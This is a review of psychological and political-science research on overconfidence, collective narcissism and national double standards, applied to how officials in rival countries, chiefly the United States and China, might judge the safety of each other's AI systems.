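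Overconfidence and fear of betrayal can together lead a state to choose war when neither would alone. Suppose a state has a 0.5 chance of winning a war for a prize worth 1, and would lose 0.2 by fighting, whatever the outcome. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The state could instead split the prize equally with its rival, but there is a 10% risk that the rival will break the agreement and take everything, so peace is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the state is overconfident and puts its chance of winning at 0.6, it values war at 0.4, which is still less than peace. If it is only fearful and puts the risk of betrayal at 30%, it values peace at 0.35, which is still more than war. If it makes both errors, it values war at 0.4 and peace at 0.35, and chooses war.

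| The state is | Peace seems worth | War seems worth | It chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.45 | 0.30 | Peace |
| Only fearful | 0.35 | 0.30 | Peace |
| Only overconfident | 0.45 | 0.40 | Peace |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.40 | War |

The two mistakes are enough to cause a war here only in combination. Johnson and Tierney add that both biases get stronger as war approaches.

The calculation works because the fear is about the rival's intentions. Fear of a rival's strength should have the opposite effect. A state that overrates both its own army and its enemy's by half will judge the odds correctly. Several of the examples in *Bad World* are fears of strength, including the exaggerated Soviet missile force of the early 1960s and the British fear of German bombers. Exaggerating an enemy's strength can still lead to an arms race, but at Munich it made Britain less willing to fight. The theory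 therefore predicts more war only if leaders exaggerate a rival's hostility more than its power.

It's also hard to show that a fear was excessive. If a state takes precautions and no attack comes, its fear may have been groundless or the precautions may have worked. This is another form of the selection problem, since deterred threats look exaggerated afterwards. Leaning towards fear may also be sensible, just as a fire alarm that sometimes goes off for burnt toast is better than one that misses a fire. Johnson and Tierney reply that if leaders were doing this deliberately, historians should find them saying so in the archives, but have found little or no evidence of it. That is a fair point, though officials may be cautious out of habit without writing down a reason.

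The negativity bias could explain the negative view of a rival's AI, which positive illusions about oneself don't explain. According to Johnson and Tierney, people also pay more attention to dangers that somebody intends than to dangers nobody intends, such as global warming. If this holds for AI, officials will worry more about a hostile government misusing it than about anyone losing control of it, even if both dangers are equally great. Johnson and Tierney didn't study AI, so this extends their argument.

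### What would settle it

In a convincing study, researchers would choose disputes before anyone knew which would end in war. At regular intervals, officials on both sides would privately record their chances of winning, how long they expected a war to last and how many people they expected to die. Neutral forecasters with access to the same intelligence would answer the same questions, which would provide a comparison even for disputes that ended peacefully.

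The explanations predict different results. If officials generally overrate their own side, their estimates should be higher than neutral ones in most disputes, including peaceful ones. If selection fully explains the overconfidence, the excess should appear mainly among governments that went on to attack. If the Rubicon theory is right, the excess should appear or grow once leaders feel committed. Asking officials about both the rival's intentions and its strength would show whether they exaggerate one more than the other.

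War outcomes alone would reveal only large errors in leaders' estimates of their chances. If leaders put their chances at 70% but won half their wars, it would take about 25 wars for that gap to be twice the standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. If they put their chances at 60%, it would take about 100. The Correlates of War project, which compiles the standard list, counts 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, and leaders recorded a usable probability before very few of them. Officials also make many smaller forecasts that can be checked within months, and these can provide much larger samples.

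## Do officials share the public's overconfidence?

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, measured how certain officials were of their judgments. Between 2015 and 2023, he surveyed students at four institutions that train national security officials, including the NATO Defense College and the US National War College. The 1,894 participants came from more than forty NATO allies and partners and made 63,130 judgments. About three-quarters of the participants were serving military officers and the rest were civilians.

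Each survey contained 30 to 40 statements, and participants estimated the chance that each was true. Most were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A few were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Overconfidence here means being too certain of one's judgments.

Officials were much too certain. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The pattern appeared in all 19 groups, among both men and women and both soldiers and civilians.

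Friedman also graded the participants with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gives a statement and its truth value, which is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Suppose an official gives each of ten statements a 90% chance of being true. Each true statement scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each false one scores (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81. The average is 0.09 if nine are true and 0.33 if only six are. Answering 50% every time always scores 0.25, so answering 90% is better only if more than seven of the ten statements are true.

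The officials' average score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.250, the score they would have received by answering 50% throughout. They had some knowledge, as they tended to give true statements higher probabilities than false ones, but their excessive certainty worsened their scores more than their knowledge improved them. Nearly all (96%) would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

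Friedman tested whether officials seemed overconfident only because they weren't used to percentages. He had some participants answer in the words that American intelligence agencies use, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

Members of the public who took one of the surveys through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online jobs, were about as overconfident as the officials. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, did better:

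| Probability given | True, officials | True, online respondents | True, Good Judgment volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The volunteers answered different questions, which may explain some of their advantage. Still, nothing here suggests that a career in national security makes people less certain of things they don't know.

### How the question affects the answer

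Friedman also tested whether officials tend to believe whatever statement they read. He asked some participants to estimate the chance that the Islamist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Only one of these can be true, so the two average answers should sum to about 100%. Across 280 questions of this kind, they summed to 110% on average, and to more than 100% on 244 of them.

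One possible reason is that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. Friedman gives the example of the aluminium tubes that Iraq was importing in 2002. American analysts concentrated on whether the tubes were for uranium centrifuges and concluded that they were, but Iraq was using them to build ordinary rockets.

If the same tendency affects judgments about AI, people would overestimate the probability of whichever possibility they are asked about. Suppose an official has no idea whether an American system or a Chinese one is safe, and so should give each a 50% chance. Colleagues ask how likely it is that the American system is safe and how likely it is that the Chinese one is dangerous, and the official answers five points too high each time. That gives the American system a 55% chance of being safe and the Chinese one 45%. Asking whether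 the American system is dangerous and the Chinese one is safe would reverse the gap. Nobody appears to have tested this with AI, but officials in Washington probably hear the first pair of questions more often than the second.

The excessive certainty was easy to reduce. Before the survey, Friedman gave a random group of participants a short text explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better with less certainty. The text included a graph of the earlier results, and participants spent an average of two minutes on it. Their mean Brier score (lower is better) was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for a group that didn't see the text.

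This comparison between two groups doesn't show that anyone improved over time or that the effect lasted beyond the survey. The group that read the text still scored worse than 0.250. About nine-tenths of its advantage came from giving less extreme answers, so the text mostly made officials more cautious.

### What "90% sure" might be worth

Suppose an American official gives an American AI system a 90% chance of being safe and a Chinese system a 10% chance, a gap of 80 percentage points. In Friedman's surveys, statements that officials gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. If this official were equally overconfident, the gap should be only 25 points. Overconfidence could therefore more than triple the gap without any favouritism. But it wouldn't explain why the official rated the American system safer, because an official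 who thought the Chinese system was safer would exaggerate the gap just as much.

These figures don't transfer directly to AI, because they depend on how many of the survey's statements were true, and nobody knows what share of superintelligent systems would be safe. If half the statements were true, an answer of 90% multiplied the odds that a statement was true by 57/43, or about 1.3. If 95% of comparable AI systems are safe, an equally reliable "90%" from the official would raise the chance that a system is safe to 96%. If only 20% are safe, it would raise the chance to 25%.

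The official may also have studied the system for months, while Friedman's participants answered quickly and had nothing at stake. Friedman says that his results measure intuition, but argues that intuition matters because first impressions influence later analysis and leaders often act on them. Senior members of George W. Bush's administration, for example, assumed that Iraq would be easy to stabilise after the invasion and made little systematic effort to check.

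Friedman's study is strong evidence that officials' quick judgments are too certain. The sample wasn't limited to Western democracies, since it included officers from Egypt, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. But no Chinese or Russian officials took part, so the study can't show whether officials in Beijing are overconfident too. Friedman also didn't test whether people favour their own country. An officer who is too sure that ISIS killed more people than Boko Haram, for example, has no patriotic reason to think so.

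### Analysts who were too cautious

Some professional intelligence analysts have been underconfident. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government unit that covers the Middle East and Africa. Fifteen analysts made the forecasts between 2005 and 2011 as part of their normal work, and attached a probability to each for internal use. One forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Experts from outside the unit later determined what had happened.

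The analysts put 94% of their forecasts on the right side of 50%, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Their main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found that changing every 90% to 100% and every 75% to 90% improved the forecasts. Friedman advises officials to make the opposite adjustment and treat something they consider likely as closer to 60% than 90%.

The two Brier scores aren't directly comparable, because the analysts chose what to forecast and may have avoided the hardest questions. However, giving the overall frequency of the forecast events as the probability every time would have scored 0.240, so the analysts' knowledge clearly helped. The analysts were also more underconfident on harder questions, where people are usually more overconfident. A later study of the unit's reports, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, looked at about 2,000 forecasts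 that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely". It again found good calibration with some underconfidence, and no evidence that easy topics explained the results.

Mandel and Barnes attribute the analysts' caution to accountability. The analysts had to defend each forecast to a manager, often after consulting other experts, and they knew that a mistake on an important subject would have serious consequences. They were more underconfident on subjects that mattered more to policymakers. Accountability is a plausible explanation, but the researchers didn't vary how accountable the analysts were, and all fifteen worked in the same unit.

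American analysts have a more mixed record. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's study of US National Intelligence Estimates, the formal assessments that intelligence agencies prepare for policymakers. The 199 judgments it examined about the spread of nuclear weapons were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. This may be the closest precedent for judging a rival's AI programme, since nuclear weapons were also a dangerous technology that other countries developed partly in secret. But analysts could eventually learn whether a country had built a bomb, and they will get much less feedback of that kind about superintelligence.

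Training that makes Friedman's officials less overconfident could harm analysts who are already cautious, like the Canadians. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that agencies warn their staff about overconfidence without first checking whether they are overconfident, which risks making cautious analysts even vaguer. An agency that wants to correct its estimates of Chinese AI should therefore check its analysts' record for overconfidence before warning them about it.

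Politicians' public remarks about AI are probably more like the answers in Friedman's surveys than like the Canadian forecasts, because a senator on a podcast doesn't have to defend a probability to a sceptical manager. An internal assessment of a Chinese laboratory might be much more careful, although the previous section's account of the Iran war suggests that a president can ignore such assessments.

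### Cadets and AI advice

There is also some direct evidence about how future officers judge AI. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

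In the easier rounds, where participants had enough information to check the AI's advice themselves, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told the AI had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told testing was still going on, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

Part of the difference may come from skill. The cadets got 77% of the practice questions right and the public 52%, so the cadets had less reason to listen to an adviser who disagreed with them. However, the difference remained when the researchers controlled for practice scores. The groups also took the survey three years apart, the public in 2022, when far fewer people had used AI, and the cadets in 2025.

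The cadets were less likely than the public to trust the AI when it was wrong, but they rejected its correct advice about as often (in 44% of trials, compared with 45% for the public). Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better result, though they can't prove it.

The experiment measured how much participants trusted the competence of a piece of software. Nobody told them which country had built it, so a cadet who carefully checks an AI's advice might still assume that American AI is safer than Chinese AI. But the result is evidence against assuming that anyone who works for a military will be naive about AI.

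### Are elites different from the public?

Most research on bias uses students or members of the public because officials are hard to recruit. To check how misleading this is, Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, collected experiments that researchers had run on both ordinary people and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. For each experiment, he compared how much a change in the scenario affected the two groups. The effects differed significantly between the groups in only 19 of 162 comparisons, or 12%, after a correction for the number of tests.

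*Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) confirmed the basic result but found a weakness in it. Guntermann and Lenz set aside 23 comparisons that they considered unsuitable, for example because they weren't political. The change in the scenario significantly affected the public in only 28 of the remaining 139. A change that affects nobody affects elites and the public equally, so most of these experiments couldn't reveal much about whether the groups differ.

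Elites responded differently from the public in 43% of the 28 cases where the public did respond. That figure is probably too high, because some effects will have looked large in the public sample by chance and would tend to look smaller in the elite sample even if the two groups responded alike. Guntermann and Lenz consider 28 cases too few for a strong conclusion. Kertzer's review therefore supports using public samples as a rough guide to officials, but it doesn't show that the two are interchangeable.

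Kertzer also compared the opinions of foreign policy elites and the American public in surveys from 1975 to 2018. The correlation between them ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic differences between the groups. He concludes that many gaps in attitudes come from "basic compositional differences" rather than from what elites know about the subject, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020).

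In *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, Li (2026) found that Americans and Chinese people each trust their own government most on AI and the rival government least. If elites usually resemble the public, many American and Chinese officials probably feel the same way, though Li didn't ask them.

Officials also seem as willing as other people to favour their own side, at least in domestic politics. Curtis Bram, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Dallas, ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public. All the groups were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power, especially people who saw their opponents as a serious threat. The experiments concern parties, not countries, but they are closer to the question about AI than Friedman's surveys are because they test partiality rather than certainty.

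### Deciding in groups

Governments rarely leave a major decision to one person, and a group might catch errors that its members would make alone. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, using large online experiments on three hawkish biases: reactive devaluation, risk-taking by people who are losing, and the assumption that harm was deliberate.

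The groups varied in how diverse their members were and in whether they were hierarchical. According to Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?* (2022), none of these arrangements reduced the biases, and groups may have been even more willing than individuals to take risks when they were losing. A committee with such biases would be likely to undervalue a Chinese proposal for joint limits on AI, as an individual official would.

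However, these were groups of online participants, who had no staff or intelligence reports and didn't have to live with the consequences. Friedman notes that other studies have found that groups can reduce bias, particularly if their members bring different information. The Canadian forecasts were also partly group work, since managers reviewed them and other experts often contributed. Having a colleague whose job is to challenge a judgment may be more useful than having a larger group.

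Who is in the group may matter too. In a talk at the University of Michigan, Kertzer (2022) presented a study of 2,881 foreign policy discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The study used machine learning to estimate how hawkish 1,073 officials were, and argued that advisers' attitudes to the use of force influence what the country does, even though the president makes the decision. If so, a president with no illusions about American AI could still end up with a policy that reflected his advisers' illusions.

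### Whom experts trust with AI

AI researchers' trust in an organisation depends on more than whether it is on their own side. In a survey of 524 people who had published at leading AI conferences, respondents had a lot of trust in scientific and international organisations to shape AI in the public interest. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies and little in Chinese ones, but they also had little trust in Facebook or in national militaries.

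This looks partly like a preference for Western companies and partly like a judgment about particular institutions. To identify national favouritism, one would need to know whether Chinese researchers trusted Chinese companies more than Western researchers did, and the averages can't show this. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and researchers' opinions may have changed a good deal since.

American national security experts have doubts about their government's ability to judge AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) reports a survey of 111 specialists that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, ran between April and July 2026. Respondents worried that the government lacks the expertise to check what AI companies tell it, according to Cybersecurity Dive. One respondent quoted in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* described policymakers as "poorly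 equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality."

If these experts are right, an official who calls American AI safe may mostly be repeating a company's assessment. The official's confidence, even if sincere, would then be weak evidence of competence. The experts may not represent the whole profession, because they were a small group and the survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

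In a larger survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in 2026, almost 70% of 350 foreign policy experts expected leading AI laboratories to be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035. They also worried that the laboratories would gain power over the governments that are supposed to oversee them. People with these fears can still believe that Chinese AI would be worse, but they don't regard AI as benign just because an American company built it.

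The published findings from these surveys don't compare how much harm officials expect from American AI and from Chinese AI, which would be the most useful comparison here. Military colleges could collect this data quickly, since Friedman needed only about twenty minutes to survey each group and give its members feedback. Half the officers could estimate the chance that American AI will cause more harm than Chinese AI, and the other half the chance that Chinese AI will cause more. If the two averages added up to more than 100%, the excess would reflect the officers' tendency to believe whatever a question suggests. The difference between the averages would show how much the officers favoured one country's AI, but not whether they were right to. A Chinese military college would have to ask its officers the same questions to show whether each side favours its own country's AI.

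## Does collective narcissism make other nations look threatening?

People can prefer their own country without fearing others. Collective narcissism, the belief that one's group is exceptional and does not get the recognition it deserves, is the kind of national feeling most reliably associated with hostility. If collective narcissism also makes foreigners look more dangerous than they are, it could help explain why people view a rival country's AI so negatively.

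Golec de Zavala, Cichocka and colleagues (2009), in *Collective Narcissism and its Social Consequences*, created the standard questionnaire for measuring collective narcissism. They took statements from tests of individual narcissism, replaced the self with the group, and cut the resulting 23 statements to nine. The Polish version used by Baba, Cichocka and Cislak (2023), in *Missing a beam in thine own eye*, includes "It really makes me angry when others criticize Poles" and a claim that the world would be much better if Poles had a major say in it. People rate how much they agree with each statement, and their score is the average of their ratings.

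The trait overlaps with several other attitudes to one's country:

- **Satisfaction** is being glad and proud to belong to the nation, whether or not foreigners admire it. People high in one tend to be high in the other, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.69.
- **Patriotism** comes in two forms. Constructive patriots criticise their country because they want it to improve. Blind patriots reject criticism, but they also tend to ignore it, while people high in collective narcissism are acutely sensitive to it.
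- **Nationalism** is the wish for one's country to dominate others. Collective narcissism is more about respect than power.
- **Individual narcissism** is an inflated view of oneself that needs constant admiration. It predicts hostility between persons better than hostility between groups.

People can base the claim to greatness on almost anything. *Collective Narcissism*, a review by Golec de Zavala, Dyduch-Hazar and Lantos (2019), mentions military strength, the protection of democratic values, and even tolerance and trustworthiness. An official who calls his country's AI uniquely benevolent could therefore be expressing collective narcissism, but only if he also resents foreigners for not acknowledging that benevolence.

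### From a slight to retaliation

The proposed mechanism comes from research on individuals, which found that people with a grand but insecure view of themselves tend to attack anyone who questions it. The argument is that people with a grand image of their country need more confirmation of it than foreigners will ever give, so they look out for slights, read hostility into ambiguous acts, and see their retaliation as self-defence.

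Some evidence supports each step. In Poland, people high in collective narcissism thought well of their nation but believed that others did not. In an experiment, Americans read an invented interview in which a foreign exchange student either praised or criticised the American character. After reading the criticism, those high in the trait were more willing to act with hostility towards the student's compatriots, who had played no part in the interview.

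As an example of an ambiguous act, researchers used the wall that the United States was building on the Mexican border in 2006, which Washington said was protection against terrorists. Mexicans high in collective narcissism tended to see the wall as an insult, and were more likely to support destructive action against American companies in Mexico (the correlation was 0.20 among 200 people). But people low in collective narcissism could also find the wall insulting, so this study can't show that those high in it misread the wall.

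An online ball game gives better evidence of misperception, because the researchers controlled what happened. Participants watched a team of their compatriots play a foreign team. In one version their team received half the throws, and in the other it received 5% and was then ignored. People high in collective narcissism complained of exclusion mostly when the game was fair. When their team really was excluded, they exaggerated how many throws it got. They seem to see threats that aren't there, but they may also overlook a real one if admitting it would be humiliating.

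Collective narcissists seem to dislike groups already seen as rivals, rather than all foreigners. Poles high in collective narcissism were more prejudiced against Jews and Syrian refugees, but not against the French or the British, whom few Poles regard as a threat. For many Americans and Chinese, such rivals would now include each other.

### How strong the link is

The 2009 paper's first study surveyed 263 students at an American university in late 2005. Those high in collective narcissism saw more danger from terrorists and hostile nuclear states, and were more likely to support the Iraq war and military force in general. The link with support for force remained after the researchers accounted for blind patriotism, authoritarianism and a preference for social hierarchy. Perceived threat explained only a small part of that link (an indirect effect of 0.05, compared with a direct one of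 0.38), so most of these students' extra support for force did not come from a greater fear of attack.

Across 38 studies with 14,592 participants, Golec de Zavala and colleagues found a small average correlation, 0.19, between collective narcissism and hostility to other groups. If both traits follow a bell curve, a person with above-average collective narcissism has about a 56% chance of being above average in hostility, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated. The results varied considerably between studies.

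The review includes two 2013 studies by Huajian Cai and Peter Gries in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most here. In both, collective narcissism was correlated with dislike of the rival country. Its correlation with prejudice against Chinese people was 0.24 among 279 Americans, and its correlation with prejudice against Americans was 0.25 among 436 Chinese participants. Its correlation with negative attitudes toward the other country's government was 0.15 among the Americans and 0.31 among the Chinese participants. Neither study was about AI.

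These correlations explain why some Americans dislike China more than others do, but not how much the average American dislikes it. Suppose Americans' estimates of the harm from Chinese AI have a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a correlation of 0.24 with collective narcissism. An American whose collective narcissism is one standard deviation above average would expect about 0.05 more harm than the average American. If every American's estimate rose by 0.3, the correlation would stay the same.

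The average person isn't especially high in collective narcissism either. In a survey of Germany, Greece, Portugal and the United Kingdom, the mean score was about 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, below the midpoint of 4, while satisfaction with the nation averaged 5.3. A belief that most people share probably has a more common cause.

### Which comes first

That four-country survey comes from *An Intergroup Approach to Collective Narcissism* (Guerra, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2022). In the first study, 936 people answered questions about a European nation that earlier participants had identified as economically stronger or culturally different. Collective narcissism correlated at 0.56 with perceived threat from that nation and at 0.41 with hostile intentions towards it. The second study asked 484 people (the paper's abstract says 434, but the national samples add up to 484) about a nation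 similar to their own, such as Austria for Germans. It measured how much they minded when others overlooked the differences between the two nations. This kind of threat correlated less strongly with collective narcissism, at 0.25.

People who were satisfied with their nation also felt more threatened. But with collective narcissism held constant, they were slightly less hostile than others. This suggests that the grievance in collective narcissism matters more for hostility than national pride does.

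The correlation in the first study may be high partly because the two questionnaires overlap. One of the threat questions was whether the other nation held too many positions of power in the European Union. People who think their own nation doesn't get its due would probably agree, even if they weren't afraid of anyone.

The survey also can't show whether narcissism makes people feel threatened or the reverse, as Guerra and colleagues acknowledge. Something else could cause both. The link between threat and narcissism was strongest in Greece, where the questions were about Germans. Greece had recently been through years of austerity, and Germany had played a leading part in the bailouts. Those events could have made Greeks feel both threatened and disrespected, even if neither feeling caused the other. American export controls could have the same effect on a Chinese engineer today.

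*A case of mistaken identity* (Guerra, Golec de Zavala and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seeing foreigners confuse one's country with a historical rival affects collective narcissism. It reports four experiments with 1,537 people in Portugal and Poland. Some participants watched a 90-second video of such mix-ups. In the Portuguese version, Whitney Houston greeted a Lisbon concert audience with "Hi Spain!" In the Polish one, Justin Bieber, on his way to Warsaw, said he was excited about visiting Russia. Other participants watched a video on another topic, such as the health benefits of turmeric. Everyone then answered the collective narcissism questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

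| Experiment | Participants | Rise in collective narcissism (points) | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Portugal | 141 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 2, Portugal | 609 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 3, Poland | 332 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 4, Poland | 455 | 0.29 | about 0.22 |

The paper gives 0.44 for the last figure, but its own means and test statistic give about 0.22. The two largest experiments found the smallest effects, so the real effect is probably nearer 0.2 than 0.5. Even so, all four found a rise, and participants were randomly assigned to the videos. This is good evidence that a slight to the nation can raise collective narcissism, at least for a few minutes.

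The evidence for the next step, from narcissism to hostility, is weaker. People with higher narcissism scores were more hostile to the rival, but the researchers didn't vary narcissism separately from the insult. The video may have annoyed people, making them both agree more with complaints about foreigners and say harsher things about Spaniards. The statistics would then look much the same even if narcissism had no effect on hostility. The video's overall effect on hostility was also very small (a correlation of 0.09), and in the largest experiment it was not statistically significant. Hostility to Spaniards was low, averaging about 1.5 out of 7.

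If threat and narcissism do cause each other, they could form a loop, though not necessarily a dangerous one. If each unit of perceived threat adds *a* units of narcissism, and each unit of narcissism adds *b* units of perceived threat, an event that raises perceived threat by 1 will eventually raise it by 1/(1 − *ab*). That total is about 1.1 if *a* and *b* are both 0.3, and about 2.8 if both are 0.8. Small effects like those in the experiments would therefore not produce a runaway spiral among citizens of one country. But a rival that retaliated would add new threats, and the total could be much larger.

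### A kinder view of people like oneself

Collective narcissism may also affect how people judge their own nation. Baba and colleagues gave Polish participants a description of a person and asked them to imagine a Poland where most people were like that. The person was high in collective narcissism, securely attached to the nation, or only weakly attached to it. Participants then predicted, for instance, whether foreigners in such a Poland would have reason to fear aggression.

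On average, participants expected by far the most hostility from a Poland full of collective narcissists, but those who were high in collective narcissism themselves expected less of it. In two studies with about 157 people each, this expected hostility fell by 0.42 and 0.50 points for each additional point on the seven-point narcissism scale. Participants high in the trait also expected more hostility than others did from Poles who were weakly attached to the nation.

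People high in collective narcissism are on average somewhat more hostile to other groups. The trait is also close to the conviction that "our people mean well". A voter who resents foreign disrespect may see little danger in giving powerful AI to leaders who share that resentment. But the studies compared different kinds of Poles rather than Poles and foreigners, so they don't show that collective narcissism makes people think their whole nation is harmless.

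### When the shares add up to too much

Some researchers use the term "national narcissism" more simply, to mean overrating what one's country has done. Zaromb and colleagues (2018), in *We Made History*, asked 6,185 students in 35 countries what their country had contributed to world history, from 0 to 100%. The national averages ranged from 11% in Switzerland to 61% in Russia, with the United States at 30%. The 35 averages added up to 1,156%, even though the study left out most of the world's countries.

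Roediger, Abel and colleagues (2019), in *Competing national memories of World War II*, surveyed 1,338 people from eight Allied and three Axis countries. People from the Allied countries estimated what share of the victory was due to their own country, and the eight national averages added up to 309%. People from Germany, Italy and Japan estimated their own country's share of the Axis war effort, and those averages added up to 140%.

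The Allied participants then had to divide 100% among all the Allies, and participants from the other ten countries rated each one too:

| Country | Own share, asked alone | Own share, dividing 100% | Share given by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (for the Soviet Union) | 75% | 64% | 20% |
| United States | 54% | 37% | 27% |
| United Kingdom | 51% | 29% | 19% |
| New Zealand | 14% | 5% | 2% |
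| All eight Allies | 309% | 191% | – |

If the shares are parts of one whole, a total above 100% means at least one claim is too high. In the first column, any two of the three largest claims add up to more than 100%, so at most one of them can be right. It's impossible to tell from the totals alone which one, if any, is right.

Outsiders' opinions don't settle the question either. They gave the United States more credit than the Soviet Union, but by Roediger and colleagues' figures, about 1.1 million Soviet soldiers died at Stalingrad alone, compared with 416,800 Americans in the entire war. Deaths are a crude measure of contribution, and American supplies helped the Soviet Union fight. Still, Russians who feel that foreigners underrate the Soviet war effort have a reasonable case. This complicates research on collective narcissism, because its questionnaire measures whether people feel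 their nation lacks recognition, not whether they are right.

The answers to the first question might not have to add up to 100%. It asked how "responsible" a country was for the victory, and if the Allies needed both the Soviet Union and the United States to win, each might be called fully responsible. But this doesn't explain the second column, where each person had to make the shares add up to 100% and the shares people gave their own countries still totaled 191% across the eight countries.

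People may overstate their country's role in history for reasons other than vanity. They learn much more about their own country's history than about anyone else's, so its achievements come to mind more easily. They also tend to overestimate small percentages. Husbands and wives overclaim too, when researchers ask them what share of the housework they do. In Putnam, Ross and colleagues' *Collective Narcissism* (2018), 2,898 Americans estimated their home state's contribution to American history. The average estimates ranged from 9% in Iowa to 41% in Virginia and totaled 907% across the 50 states, though resentment of other states probably motivated few of the respondents.

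For AI, this suggests that people could overrate their own side without any ill will. An American official who has visited American laboratories can easily recall their safety tests but may not be able to name a Chinese one. If so, having officials list the other country's safeguards before comparing the two might make them less sure of their own side's lead. In the war study, having to consider the other Allies cut the average claim from 40% to 25%, though the study didn't test anything like a comparison of safeguards.

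### Do leaders have the trait?

None of the studies described here measured collective narcissism in national leaders. The participants were mostly students, members of online panels and people researchers approached in places like railway stations. Officials often resemble the public in other ways (see the previous section), but that is a weak basis for guessing how a particular cabinet would score.

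Leaders' speeches are a poor substitute for the questionnaire as a measure of collective narcissism. Golec de Zavala and colleagues point out that leaders who simply want to dominate other countries may complain that their own is disrespected in order to mobilise citizens who feel that it is. Collective narcissism also predicts support for populist politicians, so a leader could gain from voicing the grievance without sharing it. His policy towards a rival could be just as hostile either way.

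A short version of the questionnaire has only five statements, so military colleges could easily add it to the surveys they already give officers. If officers with higher scores also expected more harm from a rival's AI, that would show the link exists among officials, but researchers would need a label-swap experiment to learn whether the trait distorts their judgment. The next section covers such experiments, including a chatbot experiment that measured collective narcissism.

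## Is the same conduct judged differently under another flag?

Urie Bronfenbrenner, a Moscow-born psychologist at Cornell University, visited the Soviet Union in the summer of 1960 and talked in Russian with people he met. They saw the United States much as Americans saw the Soviet Union. In *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations* (1961), he listed five beliefs that each side held about the other: that it was the aggressor, that its government exploited and deceived its people, that most of them did not really support the regime, that its leaders were untrustworthy, and that its policy verged on madness.

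Bronfenbrenner relied on conversations he had chosen and remembered himself, and Soviet citizens had reason to be careful with an American. A later U.S. State Department report on conversations at an American exhibition touring the Soviet Union found that visitors also distinguished the American people from the American "system". But it too warned that visitors weren't always candid, and that activists were more likely to start conversations.

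When two countries believe the same thing about each other, one can also be closer to the truth. Americans and Soviets each believed that the other's government deceived its people, but the Americans were probably more accurate, because Soviet leaders censored the press far more than American leaders did.

Bronfenbrenner also described American schoolchildren's reactions to photographs of tree-lined roads in Russia. Some thought the Russians had planted the trees to hide what was going on beyond the road, or to give prisoners work. They said American roads had trees for shade. The children had no information about either country's reasons for planting trees, so they must have inferred the motive from the name of the country.

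### Washington and Moscow

In 1965, the American psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave college students statements about things that both the United States and the Soviet Union had done, worded identically except for the name of the country. The students approved of the acts more when the statement named the United States.

A follow-up study, *A factor-analytic study of the double standard in attitudes* (Oskamp and Hartry, 1968), examined how 320 first-year students judged 50 such acts. For each country, students who were more accepting of one warlike or hostile act tended to be more accepting of others. This suggests that they recognised hostility from either country but minded it less from their own.

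However, two acts described in the same words can still differ. Each country had placed missiles near the other's territory, but a student who thought the American missiles were there to deter an invasion had a reason to judge them more kindly. Even if mistaken, that belief was about the circumstances and might have had nothing to do with loyalty.

One way to separate loyalty from such beliefs is to ask people from a third country. *U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions* (1992) repeated some of Oskamp's statements, added newer ones, and gave parallel questionnaires to American and French-Canadian university students. Both groups had a double standard in favour of the United States, but the Americans' was stronger.

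The French Canadians were not judging their own country, so simple national pride can't explain their double standard. It might explain why the Americans' double standard was larger. But Canada was an American ally, and a student in Quebec probably got much of the same news as one in New York, so the French Canadians weren't neutral judges. Students in India or Sweden would have made a better comparison.

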